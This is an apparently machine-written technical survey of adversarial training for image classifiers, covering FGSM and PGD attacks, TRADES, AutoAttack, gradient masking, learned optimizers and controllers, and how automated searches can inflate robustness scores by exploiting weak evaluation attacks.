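# Learning how to train robust models: learned optimizers, search controllers and architecture search

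## What robust training is and which parts of it can be learned

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, so that small, deliberate changes to an input do not change the model's answer. Such a model is called *robust*. Ordinary training does not produce robust models. A network that classifies everyday photographs well can get nearly all of them wrong after a change to every pixel that is too small to notice.

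In adversarial training, people usually decide by hand which attack to train against, how to update the model's weights, when to stop, and which network to train. Some researchers have instead made some of these decisions with a learned component, such as a small neural network that computes the weight updates, or with an automated search.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network assign a different label of their choosing. The search succeeded for every image on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. Random noise did far less damage. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a pixel scale from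 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero, whereas random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely legible but still left 51% of them correctly classified. Many of the adversarial images also fooled other networks, trained with different settings or on different data. The definition has changed little since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that is very close to a real one and that the network gets wrong.

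A classifier with two input features shows how this can happen. It computes the score $2x_1 - x_2$ and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The input (0.5, 0.3) scores 0.7, so the classifier answers "cat". Suppose an attacker can change each feature by at most 0.3, a limit called the *perturbation budget*, $\epsilon$. The attacker lowers the first feature to 0.2 and raises the second to 0.6. The score becomes 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the answer changes to "dog". Each feature moved against the sign of its weight, so both changes lowered the score, by a total of 0.3 × (2 + 1) = 0.9. If the attacker moves either feature in the other direction, the score stays positive, which is why random noise makes a poor attack.

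For any linear classifier with weights $w$, the largest possible drop in the score is $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that this sum grows with the number of inputs while the change to any one input stays tiny. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. If the weights averaged 0.1 in absolute value, a budget of 8/255 (eight steps on a brightness scale of 255) could move the score by about 9.6.

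A deep network has no single weight vector from which to read off the signs. Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient of the loss with respect to the input instead, and called the result the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the loss. With an ordinary logistic loss, the gradient in the two-feature example has signs (−1, +1), and one FGSM step lands on (0.2, 0.6). For logistic regression, no attack within the budget does better. For deep networks, FGSM only approximates the strongest attack, perhaps more roughly than its inventors thought when they attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different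 linear pieces of the network, and that the function bends more along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

If the loss bends on the way, it makes sense to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack:

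$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any feature that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to the limit. In the two-feature example with $\alpha = 0.2$, the first step leads to (0.3, 0.5), which has a score of 0.1 and which the model still classifies as a cat. The second step leads to (0.1, 0.7), which is outside the budget, so the projection returns it to (0.2, 0.6).

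PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point, so the case for trusting it is empirical. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a model which withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients. Such a model may still be vulnerable to other attacks if its defence relies on *gradient masking*, which makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

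### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The *inner maximization* looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most, with the weights held fixed. The *outer minimization* changes the weights to lower the loss at that perturbation. The worst perturbation can change when the weights do, but Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions and exact maximizers, a step that helps against the current perturbation also helps against the worst one. Neural networks with standard activation functions are not smooth, and PGD finds only approximate maximizers, so the justification for using this method on them is that the loss on attacked images fell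 steadily in practice.

The strength of the training attack matters a good deal. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on FGSM examples and cut its error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But when Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large budgets, their networks fitted the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. Network size also matters, since small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every input. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their wide network trained against PGD reached a *clean accuracy* (on unaltered test images) of 87.3% and a *robust accuracy* (on attacked ones) of 45.8% under 20 PGD steps. With ordinary training, the same network reached 95.2% on clean images.

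That loss of clean accuracy is the subject of Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. A model can fail on an attacked input for two reasons: it was already wrong on the clean input, or it was right but the clean input lies within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary. Robust error is the sum of the two. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

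$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')\big) \Big]$$

The first term penalizes wrong answers on clean inputs. The second penalizes any difference between the output on a clean input and on its perturbed version, regardless of the label. This second term is usually a KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, as in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). The attack has to start from the clean input plus a little random noise, because at the clean input itself both the difference and its gradient are zero.

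The weight $1/\lambda$ controls how much clean accuracy is traded for robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 (a mid-sized image network) on CIFAR-10 with $1/\lambda$ set to 0.1, 1 and 5. Clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.0% to 81.7%, while robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 44.7% to 50.6%. No value is correct in itself, so someone has to decide how much clean accuracy to give up.

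### One iteration, choice by choice

One iteration of adversarial training runs roughly as follows. The values are typical for CIFAR-10 and come mostly from the baseline in Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. Italics mark the choices that a person normally makes. One of them, the *architecture*, is chosen before the first iteration.

1. Draw 128 training images and randomly crop and flip them. (*Batch size, data augmentation.*)
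2. Move each image to a random starting point within 8/255 of the original. (*Budget, kind of random start.*)
3. Take ten PGD steps of 2/255 against the current weights, projecting after each. (*Attack, number of steps, step size.*)
4. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, or the TRADES loss on clean and perturbed images together, and its gradient with respect to the weights. (*Training objective.*)
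5. Update the weights by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. (*Weight optimizer, learning rate, weight decay.*)
6. Consult the schedule: over 110 passes through the data, cut the learning rate tenfold at passes 100 and 105, and keep the version of the model that did best under attack. (*Schedule, stopping rule.*)

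Step 3 is the expensive one. Zhang and colleagues put adversarial training at more than ten times the cost of ordinary training.

Several of these choices seem minor, and researchers long treated them that way. Pang and colleagues compared the settings of some twenty published methods and found that weight decay ranged from 0.0001 to 0.0005 and training length from 30 to 300 passes through the data. They then varied one setting at a time. A slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 percentage points. Replacing SGD with Adam, the most popular optimizer in ordinary deep learning, raised clean accuracy from 82.5% to 83.2% but lowered robust accuracy from 48.5% to 44.0% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks commonly used as a test. Quadrupling the batch size on a larger network lowered robust accuracy under PGD from 56.6% to 50.2%, but quadrupling the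 learning rate as well recovered most of the loss. Gradually raising the budget at the start of training had almost no effect.

A weak attack can understate how much a training choice reduces robustness. In one experiment, stopping the training attack as soon as the model misclassified the example by a set margin raised clean accuracy by about 4 points. It reduced accuracy by less than 1 point under ten-step PGD, but by about 2 points under AutoAttack.

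These numbers also affect how to read early comparisons between methods. TRADES scored 56.6% against 47.0% for PGD training under the same 20-step attack. But the TRADES code stopped training one pass through the training data after the learning rate dropped, and Pang and colleagues cite later benchmarks in which PGD training with early stopping matched nearly every proposed improvement, including TRADES. Some of the gap probably came from the stopping rule. TRADES still has some merit, since retraining it with Pang and colleagues' better settings set a new best result on AutoAttack.

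### Two levels of training

Now suppose that a machine makes one of the italicized choices. Write $\phi$ for the parameters that govern the choice. They might be a single learning rate, or the weights of a small network that computes updates. Training for $T$ steps under $\phi$ produces final weights $\theta_T(\phi)$, and a score on held-out data, the *meta-objective*, judges them:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - U_\phi(g_t, \dots), \qquad \min_\phi \; M(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[ L_{\text{val}}(\theta_T(\phi)) \big]$$

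Here $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$ and $U_\phi$ is the update rule. For plain SGD, $U_\phi$ multiplies the gradient by a single number $\phi$, the learning rate. *Meta-training* is the search for a good $\phi$.

The meta-objective can reward a property that appears nowhere in the training loss. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), in *Using learned optimizers to make models robust to input noise*, trained classifiers only on clean images but scored the update rule by the classifier's loss on validation images with noise or other non-adversarial corruptions added. For adversarial robustness, the validation loss would include an attack. Each proper evaluation of $\phi$ would then take a complete run of adversarial training followed by an attack on the trained model, and few people have enough compute to do this thousands of times.

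So researchers take shortcuts, and the shortcut determines what $\phi$ learns. *LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains a "strategy network" that sets the strength of the attack for each image. It scores this network after a single weight update, using both the classifier's loss under a fixed reference attack and its loss on clean images. *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (Xiong and Hsieh, 2020) trains a small network to replace PGD and scores it only by how much it raises the classifier's loss while both are training. This objective rewards a strong attacker but doesn't measure whether the classifier becomes robust, which has to be tested at the end.

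Papers on these topics use "inner" and "outer" in different ways. Mądry and colleagues, like Xiong and Hsieh, call the attack the "inner" problem and training the weights the "outer" problem. Metz and colleagues call training the weights the "inner" problem and training the optimizer the "outer" one. From here on, "inner" and "outer" refer only to the two halves of adversarial training, and terms concerning the training of $\phi$ take the prefix "meta".

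### Three ways to improve the procedure

A toy problem shows how each works. The model has one weight, $\theta$, which starts at 1, and its loss is $\theta^2/2$. Training consists of one gradient step with learning rate $\phi$, currently 0.1, and the meta-objective is the loss after that step. The initial gradient is 1, so the step changes $\theta$ to $1 - \phi = 0.9$.

*Differentiating through training* applies the chain rule to the whole procedure. The derivative of the final loss with respect to the weight is 0.9, and the derivative of the weight with respect to $\phi$ is −1, so $dM/d\phi = -0.9$, which means a higher learning rate would lower the loss. One backward pass through the run gives this derivative for every component of $\phi$, however many there are. However, every operation must be differentiable, and the computer must store or recompute every step. Long runs also multiply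 many factors together, and the product can explode. Xiong and Hsieh differentiate through only about ten attack steps and report no such problem.

*Evolution strategies* need no derivatives. They run the training with slightly different versions of $\phi$ and compare the scores. With learning rates of 0.15 and 0.05 the final losses are 0.361 and 0.451, and the difference divided by the gap of 0.1 is again −0.9. When $\phi$ has many components, one draws random directions $u_i$ and averages:

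$$\nabla_\phi M \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{M(\phi + s u_i) - M(\phi - s u_i)}{2s} \, u_i$$

where $s$ is the size of the nudge. Each term costs two training runs, and the estimate gets noisier as $\phi$ grows. Metz and colleagues chose this route all the same, because gradients obtained by differentiating through training can be noisier still. They used a truncated form, which scores short stretches of training instead of whole runs.

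*REINFORCE* suits choices from a menu. There is no derivative with respect to "seven attack steps", because nothing lies between seven and eight. The remedy is to let $\phi$ set the probability of each option, draw an option $a$, observe a reward $R(a)$ and use

$$\nabla_\phi \, \mathbb{E}[R(a)] = \mathbb{E}\big[ R(a) \, \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(a) \big]$$

Suppose the learning rate must be 0.05 or 0.15, each with probability one half, and the reward is minus the final loss. The average reward is −0.406. Drawing 0.15 gives a reward of −0.361, which is better than average, so the probability of 0.15 goes up. Drawing 0.05 gives −0.451, so its probability goes down. Subtracting the average makes the gradient less noisy without changing its expected value. Jia and colleagues use REINFORCE because their strategy network chooses the number of attack steps, which must be a whole number. The method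 needs only a score from the training run, but it learns slowly because that one score reflects many choices at once.

### Telling the methods apart

Papers use "learned", "automatic" and "meta" loosely, but most methods can be sorted by what the learned or searched part outputs and how often it acts.

| Kind of method | What it outputs | How often it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weight optimizer | A change to every weight | Every training step |
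| Learned attacker | A change to every pixel of the perturbed image | Every attack step, several times per training step |
| Controller | A setting, such as the budget or number of attack steps | Once per image, batch or stage of training |
| Architecture search | The structure of a network | Once, before the final training run |
| Hyperparameter tuning | A fixed list of settings | Once per complete training run |

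The first two rows share a technique, because a learned attacker is also a learned optimizer, but it updates pixels instead of weights. Xiong and Hsieh's attacker has only 120 parameters because it applies the same small network to each pixel value separately. Controllers overlap with architecture search, since some searches use a controller to propose networks. In those cases, the method's category depends on its output.

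How often a component acts is also different from how often it learns. The strategy network of Jia and colleagues acts on every image, but learning at every step made training a ResNet-18 take 1,378 minutes, against 261 for ordinary PGD training. With the setting they adopted, apparently one update of the strategy network for every 40 of the classifier, the time fell to 365 minutes. (Their text gives the ratio the other way round, which does not fit the timings.)

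Ordinary hyperparameter tuning is the baseline that the other methods in the table have to beat. It can take a lot of compute. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, tested 19,208 configurations, which took about 50,000 GPU hours. Their training had a standard phase and an adversarial phase, and tuning each separately cut the error by up to 80% on clean inputs and up to 43% on adversarial ones. Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, had already concluded that no single group of settings works well everywhere. They proposed automated tuning that maximizes robustness while keeping the loss of clean accuracy under a fixed limit.

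Tuning and learning differ in degree. Metz and colleagues treat Adam with a tuned learning rate as an extreme case of the family that includes their own optimizer, with one adjustable number instead of a small network. A learned method should therefore be compared with a tuned baseline rather than a default one. Jia and colleagues gave random search and two automatic tuning methods the same attack settings and ranges as their strategy network, and the network scored higher under every attack they tried. Many comparisons in this field lack a tuned baseline. Weight decay alone made a difference of 7 points, so a gain of 1 or 2 over an untuned baseline could have many causes besides the learned method.

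## How robustness is tested and how a learned method can game the test

Robust accuracy under a particular attack can exceed true robust accuracy, the share of images for which no adversarial example exists anywhere within the budget, because an attack can miss an adversarial example that exists:

$$R_A = R + G_A$$

Here $R_A$ is the accuracy under attack $A$, $R$ is the true robust accuracy, and $G_A$ is the share of images for which an adversarial example exists but the attack doesn't find it. $G_A$ cannot be negative, so accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the model on the altered image, but an attack may fail only because it is weak.

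Running several attacks gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose two attacks each break 40 of 100 images, with 25 images in common. Either attack alone gives a bound of 60%, but together they break 55 images, which lowers the bound to 45%.

### Gradient masking

$G_A$ can be very large when the attack follows gradients and the model has no useful ones. Suppose the two-feature classifier with the score $2x_1 - x_2$ first rounds each feature to one decimal place. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. The model looks perfectly robust at (0.5, 0.3), even though the adversarial example at (0.2, 0.6) still works.

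Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways a defence can cause such gradient masking, and a way for an attacker to get around each. *Shattered* gradients are missing or wrong, as with rounding. The attacker runs the model normally but computes the gradient as if the rounding step did nothing. In the example, this restores the signs (−1, +1), and a single step of 0.3 reaches (0.2, 0.6). *Stochastic* gradients come from randomness inside the model, which the attacker averages out over many draws (expectation over transformation, or EOT). *Vanishing or exploding* gradients come from very long computations, and the attacker can often avoid them with a change of variables.

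Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference whose inventors claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and their attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Adversarial training with PGD, one of the two defences that did not mask gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

The paper also listed five warning signs of masking:

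1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
2. Black-box attacks, which see only the model's outputs, do better than attacks with full access.
3. Attacks with an unlimited budget succeed less than 100% of the time.
4. Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
5. A larger budget does not make attacks more successful.

In each case, a stronger attacker does no better than a weaker one, or an attack fails where success must be possible, so the attacker's search has probably got stuck. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might be incomplete. Newer checks run automatically but are also incomplete. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested one that flagged 11 of 12 configurations known to mask gradients. With so few configurations, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 64% to 100%.

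### AutoAttack

Many weak evaluations came from badly tuned attacks, so *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of attacks that need no tuning.

| Attack | How it searches | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss, with a self-adjusting step size | 100 iterations |
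| Targeted APGD-DLR | The same search on a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | 900 iterations |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to each of nine wrong classes | 900 iterations |
| Square Attack | Random search that uses the model's output scores but no gradients | 5,000 queries |

APGD begins with a step size of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stalled. After halving, it resumes from the best point found.

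The second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), guards against a kind of masking that can arise by accident. A network gives each class a raw score, or *logit*. Suppose the correct class leads by 3. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes no decision, but the lead becomes 300 and the probability of any other class falls to about $10^{-130}$, which a computer rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then vanishes. The DLR loss is

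$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Any scaling factor cancels. Croce and Hein attacked one CIFAR-10 model whose gradients vanished in this way. It kept 79.67% accuracy under APGD-CE but only 41.16% under targeted APGD-DLR. For another model the two figures were 89.48% and 0.00%.

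AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein applied it to 49 models without random components. Accuracy was lower than originally reported for 48 of them, and more than 10 points lower for 13. They described AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

Stronger attacks have since gained little against models that rely on ordinary adversarial training, but more against unusual defences. The attack in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) lowered AutoAttack's figure by about 0.1 points on several adversarially trained models. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) used a learned attacker in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* and got a lower figure than AutoAttack on all 12 defences they studied.

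### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence by someone who has studied how it works. By 2020 nearly all papers on new defences included one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had passed such a test, and got around every one. They needed no new techniques. In most cases they found a better loss function and then ran something close to plain gradient descent.

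One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, replaces a network's activation function with one that keeps the $k$ largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can change which values are kept, so the loss jumps and the gradient at a point describes only a very small area around it. The inventors had reported an accuracy of 50.0% for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40, but it seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations of each image, which smooths out the jumps. 100 steps of this attack reduced the accuracy to 0.16%.

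AutoAttack had reduced what looks like the same defence, perhaps in a slightly different version, to 18.50% robust accuracy. Square Attack caused most of the drop, while FAB failed on every image that the model had classified correctly. An attack that was not tailored to the defence was therefore enough to discredit the original claim, but it still greatly overestimated the defence's robustness.

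Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) automated part of the work in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. They noticed that experts reuse the same building blocks, and defined a search space from them: attack algorithms with their settings, loss functions, and changes to the network that make it easier to attack.

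1. Try removing each removable layer, or replacing its gradient with a smooth approximation, and keep the altered network that is easiest to attack.
2. Try many combinations of attack, settings and loss on a small sample of images. A statistical model of earlier trials proposes the next settings.
3. Keep the best quarter, double the sample and repeat until one attack is left.
4. Start again on the images that this attack failed to break, and add the next winner to the sequence.

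The altered network only produces candidates, and each one must also fool the real model. Yao and colleagues tested 24 defences. On 10 of them, their attacks found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack did, and on the other 14 they were about as strong or slightly stronger. People still had to invent any new kinds of attack.

Every adversarial example found by a search for attacks is real, so the search's measured success on the tested images can't be overstated. But a search for defences can make a model look more robust than it is, because the attacks used to test it may miss adversarial examples.

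### A ranking that reverses

In the experiments for their strategy network, Jia and colleagues compared ten training methods on CIFAR-10, all using the same WideResNet-34-10 architecture (34 layers, ten times the standard width). One of them, GAIRAT, gives more weight to training images that PGD can make the model misclassify in few steps. Its results differ greatly depending on the attack used to test it.

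| Accuracy (%) | Plain PGD training | GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 85.17 | 86.30 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 56.07 | 60.64 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 54.88 | 58.74 |
| C&W | 53.91 | 45.57 |
| AutoAttack | 51.69 | 40.30 |

GAIRAT leads by 4.6 points under ten PGD steps and ranks second of the ten methods, but under AutoAttack it trails by 11.4 points and ranks last. Increasing PGD to 50 steps lowers GAIRAT's score by only 1.9 points, so a longer PGD run would not have exposed the problem. The C&W attack, which targets the gap between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, is enough to reverse the order. GAIRAT sets its weights based on how PGD behaves, which may be why its apparent robustness is specific to PGD.

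MART, another of the ten, shows a milder reversal. Its accuracy is 2.9 points higher than that of plain PGD training under ten-step PGD, but 0.6 points lower under AutoAttack.

### When the attack becomes the target

People designed GAIRAT by hand. A learned method is more likely to exploit flaws in the test, because it tries many candidates and keeps whichever scores best. If the meta-objective is accuracy under attack $A$, the search maximizes $R + G_A$, so it can raise the score either by making the model more robust, which increases $R$, or by making the attack miss more often, which increases $G_A$.

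A hypothetical controller chooses what to add to a network and receives the accuracy under ten-step PGD as its reward. Adding nothing scores 51%. A helpful component makes the network slightly more robust and scores 52%. A third option injects random noise, which disrupts PGD and raises the score to 61%, although true robust accuracy is at most 45%. The controller initially picks each option with probability one third, so the average reward is about 54.7. Only the noise scores above that average, so REINFORCE raises its probability and, on average, lowers that of the other two, including the helpful component. After enough rounds the controller picks the noise almost every time. The reported accuracy is then 10 points higher than with nothing added, but the model is less robust.

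The figures for the noise are close to those from a real case. Parametric Noise Injection adds random noise to a network's weights and learns the strength of the noise during adversarial training. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, trained it on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a budget of 4/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD was 50.94% without the noise and 60.60% with it. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise. The defence had passed all five warning-sign checks, so passing them does not rule out gradient masking.

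A search can also find less obvious tricks. Scaling the logits by a single number is enough to hide the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and a learned optimizer could produce the same effect by letting the last layer's weights grow. A model can also overfit the attack used in training without any controller. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested FreeAT, a fast form of adversarial training, on CIFAR-10 at four budgets. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 40.23% and 28.04% at two of them and 0.00% at the other two. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, another fast method called N-FGSM stayed within about a percentage point of ten-step PGD training at three budgets but fell to 0.00% at the fourth, where PGD training kept 4.13%. A controller that can weaken the training attack to save time might cause the same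 kind of overfitting.

Chance also inflates the best score in a search. Suppose a search compares 1,000 candidates that all have a robust accuracy of 50%, and scores each on a fresh sample of 1,000 images. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 points, and the best of the 1,000 will look about 5 points better than it is. If every candidate is scored on the same images, the scores rise and fall together, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

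### Safeguards

The attack that scores candidates during the search should not also be the final test, for the same reason that training images do not belong in the test set. Keeping the two separate is easy because AutoAttack takes too much computation for most searches. An image that resists every attack in it takes 1,900 iterations and 5,000 further queries, against ten iterations for the PGD attack that is practical in most searches. The test attack also has to differ in kind, since more PGD steps would not have exposed GAIRAT's weakness. Jia and colleagues reward their strategy network using ten-step PGD, so their results against that attack are weak evidence. Their gains hold up under AutoAttack, which is better evidence. AutoAttack results would become less reliable if the attack were part of the meta-objective, or if researchers tried many designs and published the one with the best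 AutoAttack score.

Evaluators then have to attack the component the search chose, by averaging over its randomness, replacing steps that have no gradient, or trying a loss that bypasses it. They should run the same attack on the baseline. Popovic and colleagues could tell that the noise did harm only because they had also trained the network without it.

Baselines need as much compute as the learned method, including the compute used for the search. The strategy network of Jia and colleagues lengthened training by 40%, so a fair comparison would give plain PGD training the same extra time for tuning or a larger network. If a search tried 1,000 configurations, its best result should be compared with the best of a similar number of ordinary runs.

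Finally, the whole procedure, including the search, needs to be repeated with several random seeds. Retraining only the winning configuration measures variation from the final training run but not from the search. Even with a perfect attack, a robust accuracy near 50% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images has a standard error of 0.5 points. Variation between training runs adds to this, and for FreeAT it reached 0.73 points at one budget.

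### Where the best results stand

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it also lists the best known estimate from any attack, so a model's figure can still fall after publication. Models without robust training score lowest. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all such models to below 0.1.

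*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard's entries in July 2026. The 98 models listed for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, none published after 2024, had an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. The best, a WideResNet-94-16 with a method called MeanSparse, had a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%, which is 5.9 points below the clean accuracy of the best ordinary model. For ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255, and the 30 models listed averaged 46.69% robust and 73.12% clean accuracy. The ten most robust averaged 77.94% on clean images, against 91.0% for the best ordinary model.

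Network size explains much of the robustness at the top of the CIFAR-10 list. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gives first place to a different entry, by Bartoldson and colleagues, but it is also a WideResNet-94-16. This network has nearly eight times as many weights as the WideResNet-34-10 common in research papers, and the compute needed for each training step grows roughly in proportion. Among older entries, two training recipes in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* gained 3.1 and 3.5 points under AutoAttack when a WideResNet-70-16 replaced a WideResNet-28-10. Size is not the only factor, though, since a WideResNet-28-10 holds ninth place.

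Extra training images seem to matter more. Gowal and colleagues reached 57.20% with a WideResNet-70-16 and no additional data, the best such result when Jia and colleagues wrote. With additional photographs, the same architecture reached 65.88%. A related recipe that instead used images from a generative model reached 64.25%. The recipes also differ in other details, so the extra data may not account for the whole gain of 7 to 9 points. Larger networks and more images both require more compute.

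Changes to the training procedure alone have moved results much less. In the comparison by Jia and colleagues, which used one architecture and no extra data, the methods that beat plain PGD training under AutoAttack scored between 52.2% and 55.5%, compared with 51.7% for PGD. Their larger model, at 57.61%, appears to be the one that *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ranks 43rd, almost 18 points below the top. Small differences in testing also matter on this scale. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a reduced version of AutoAttack on a quarter of the test images, and its figures were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. A gain of one or two points from a learned method is therefore credible only if the baseline uses the same network and data and is tested with the same version of the attack.

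## How optimizers are learned and how far they generalize

The choice of weight optimizer matters for robustness, as Pang and colleagues found when they replaced SGD with Adam. People designed both rules for ordinary training, so a rule learned from experience might suit adversarial training better. It would first have to work on networks unlike the small ones used to train it, an ability known as *meta-generalization*. Most of the evidence on this comes from ordinary training without attacks. (A learned optimizer is an update rule, and should not be confused with a trained model that itself performs optimization, the subject of Hubinger and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization* from 2019.)

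### One small network for all the weights

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the update rule with an LSTM, a small network that carries a memory from one step to the next. For each weight, the LSTM takes the current gradient $g_t$ and its memory $s_t$, and produces an update $u_t$ and a new memory:

$$(u_t,\, s_{t+1}) = m_\phi(g_t,\, s_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + u_t$$

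The "coordinate-wise" LSTM uses the same parameters $\phi$ for every weight but keeps a separate memory for each, because a single network that read all the gradients at once would be far too large. It has two layers of 20 units, or about 5,000 parameters by a rough count, and can be applied to a network of any size.

The memory lets the rule treat two weights differently even when their current gradients are equal. Suppose one weight's gradient has been +1 for ten steps, while another's has alternated between +1 and −1 and is now +1. SGD moves both by the same amount. A rule with a memory can take a long step for the steady gradient and a short one for the alternating one. Momentum does this with a fixed formula, whereas the LSTM learns how to do it. The LSTM needs more storage, since it keeps 80 numbers for every weight and Adam keeps two.

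The obvious meta-objective is the loss at the end of training. Andrychowicz and colleagues instead added up the loss over all $T$ steps:

$$M(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(\theta_t(\phi))\Big]$$

They did so because they trained the LSTM on short stretches of each run, and a stretch that stops before the run ends has no final loss to train on.

Andrychowicz and colleagues mainly tested their LSTM optimizer on a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 20 units, trained for 100 steps. The LSTM clearly beat SGD, Adam and two other standard optimizers, each with a tuned learning rate but otherwise default settings. It kept its lead when they trained for 200 steps, used 40 hidden units or added a second hidden layer. It no longer generalized when they changed the activation function from a sigmoid to a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and is standard in modern networks. For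 a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, they had to train a separate LSTM for each of the network's two kinds of layer, because the two kinds needed different updates.

### Searching for a formula

Another approach searches for a short formula. In *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Bello, Zoph and colleagues used a controller that writes update rules in a small language of mathematical operations. They trained a small network briefly with each rule and rewarded the controller with the resulting accuracy. One rule they found multiplies the gradient by $e$ when the gradient and its running average have the same sign, and by $1/e$ otherwise.

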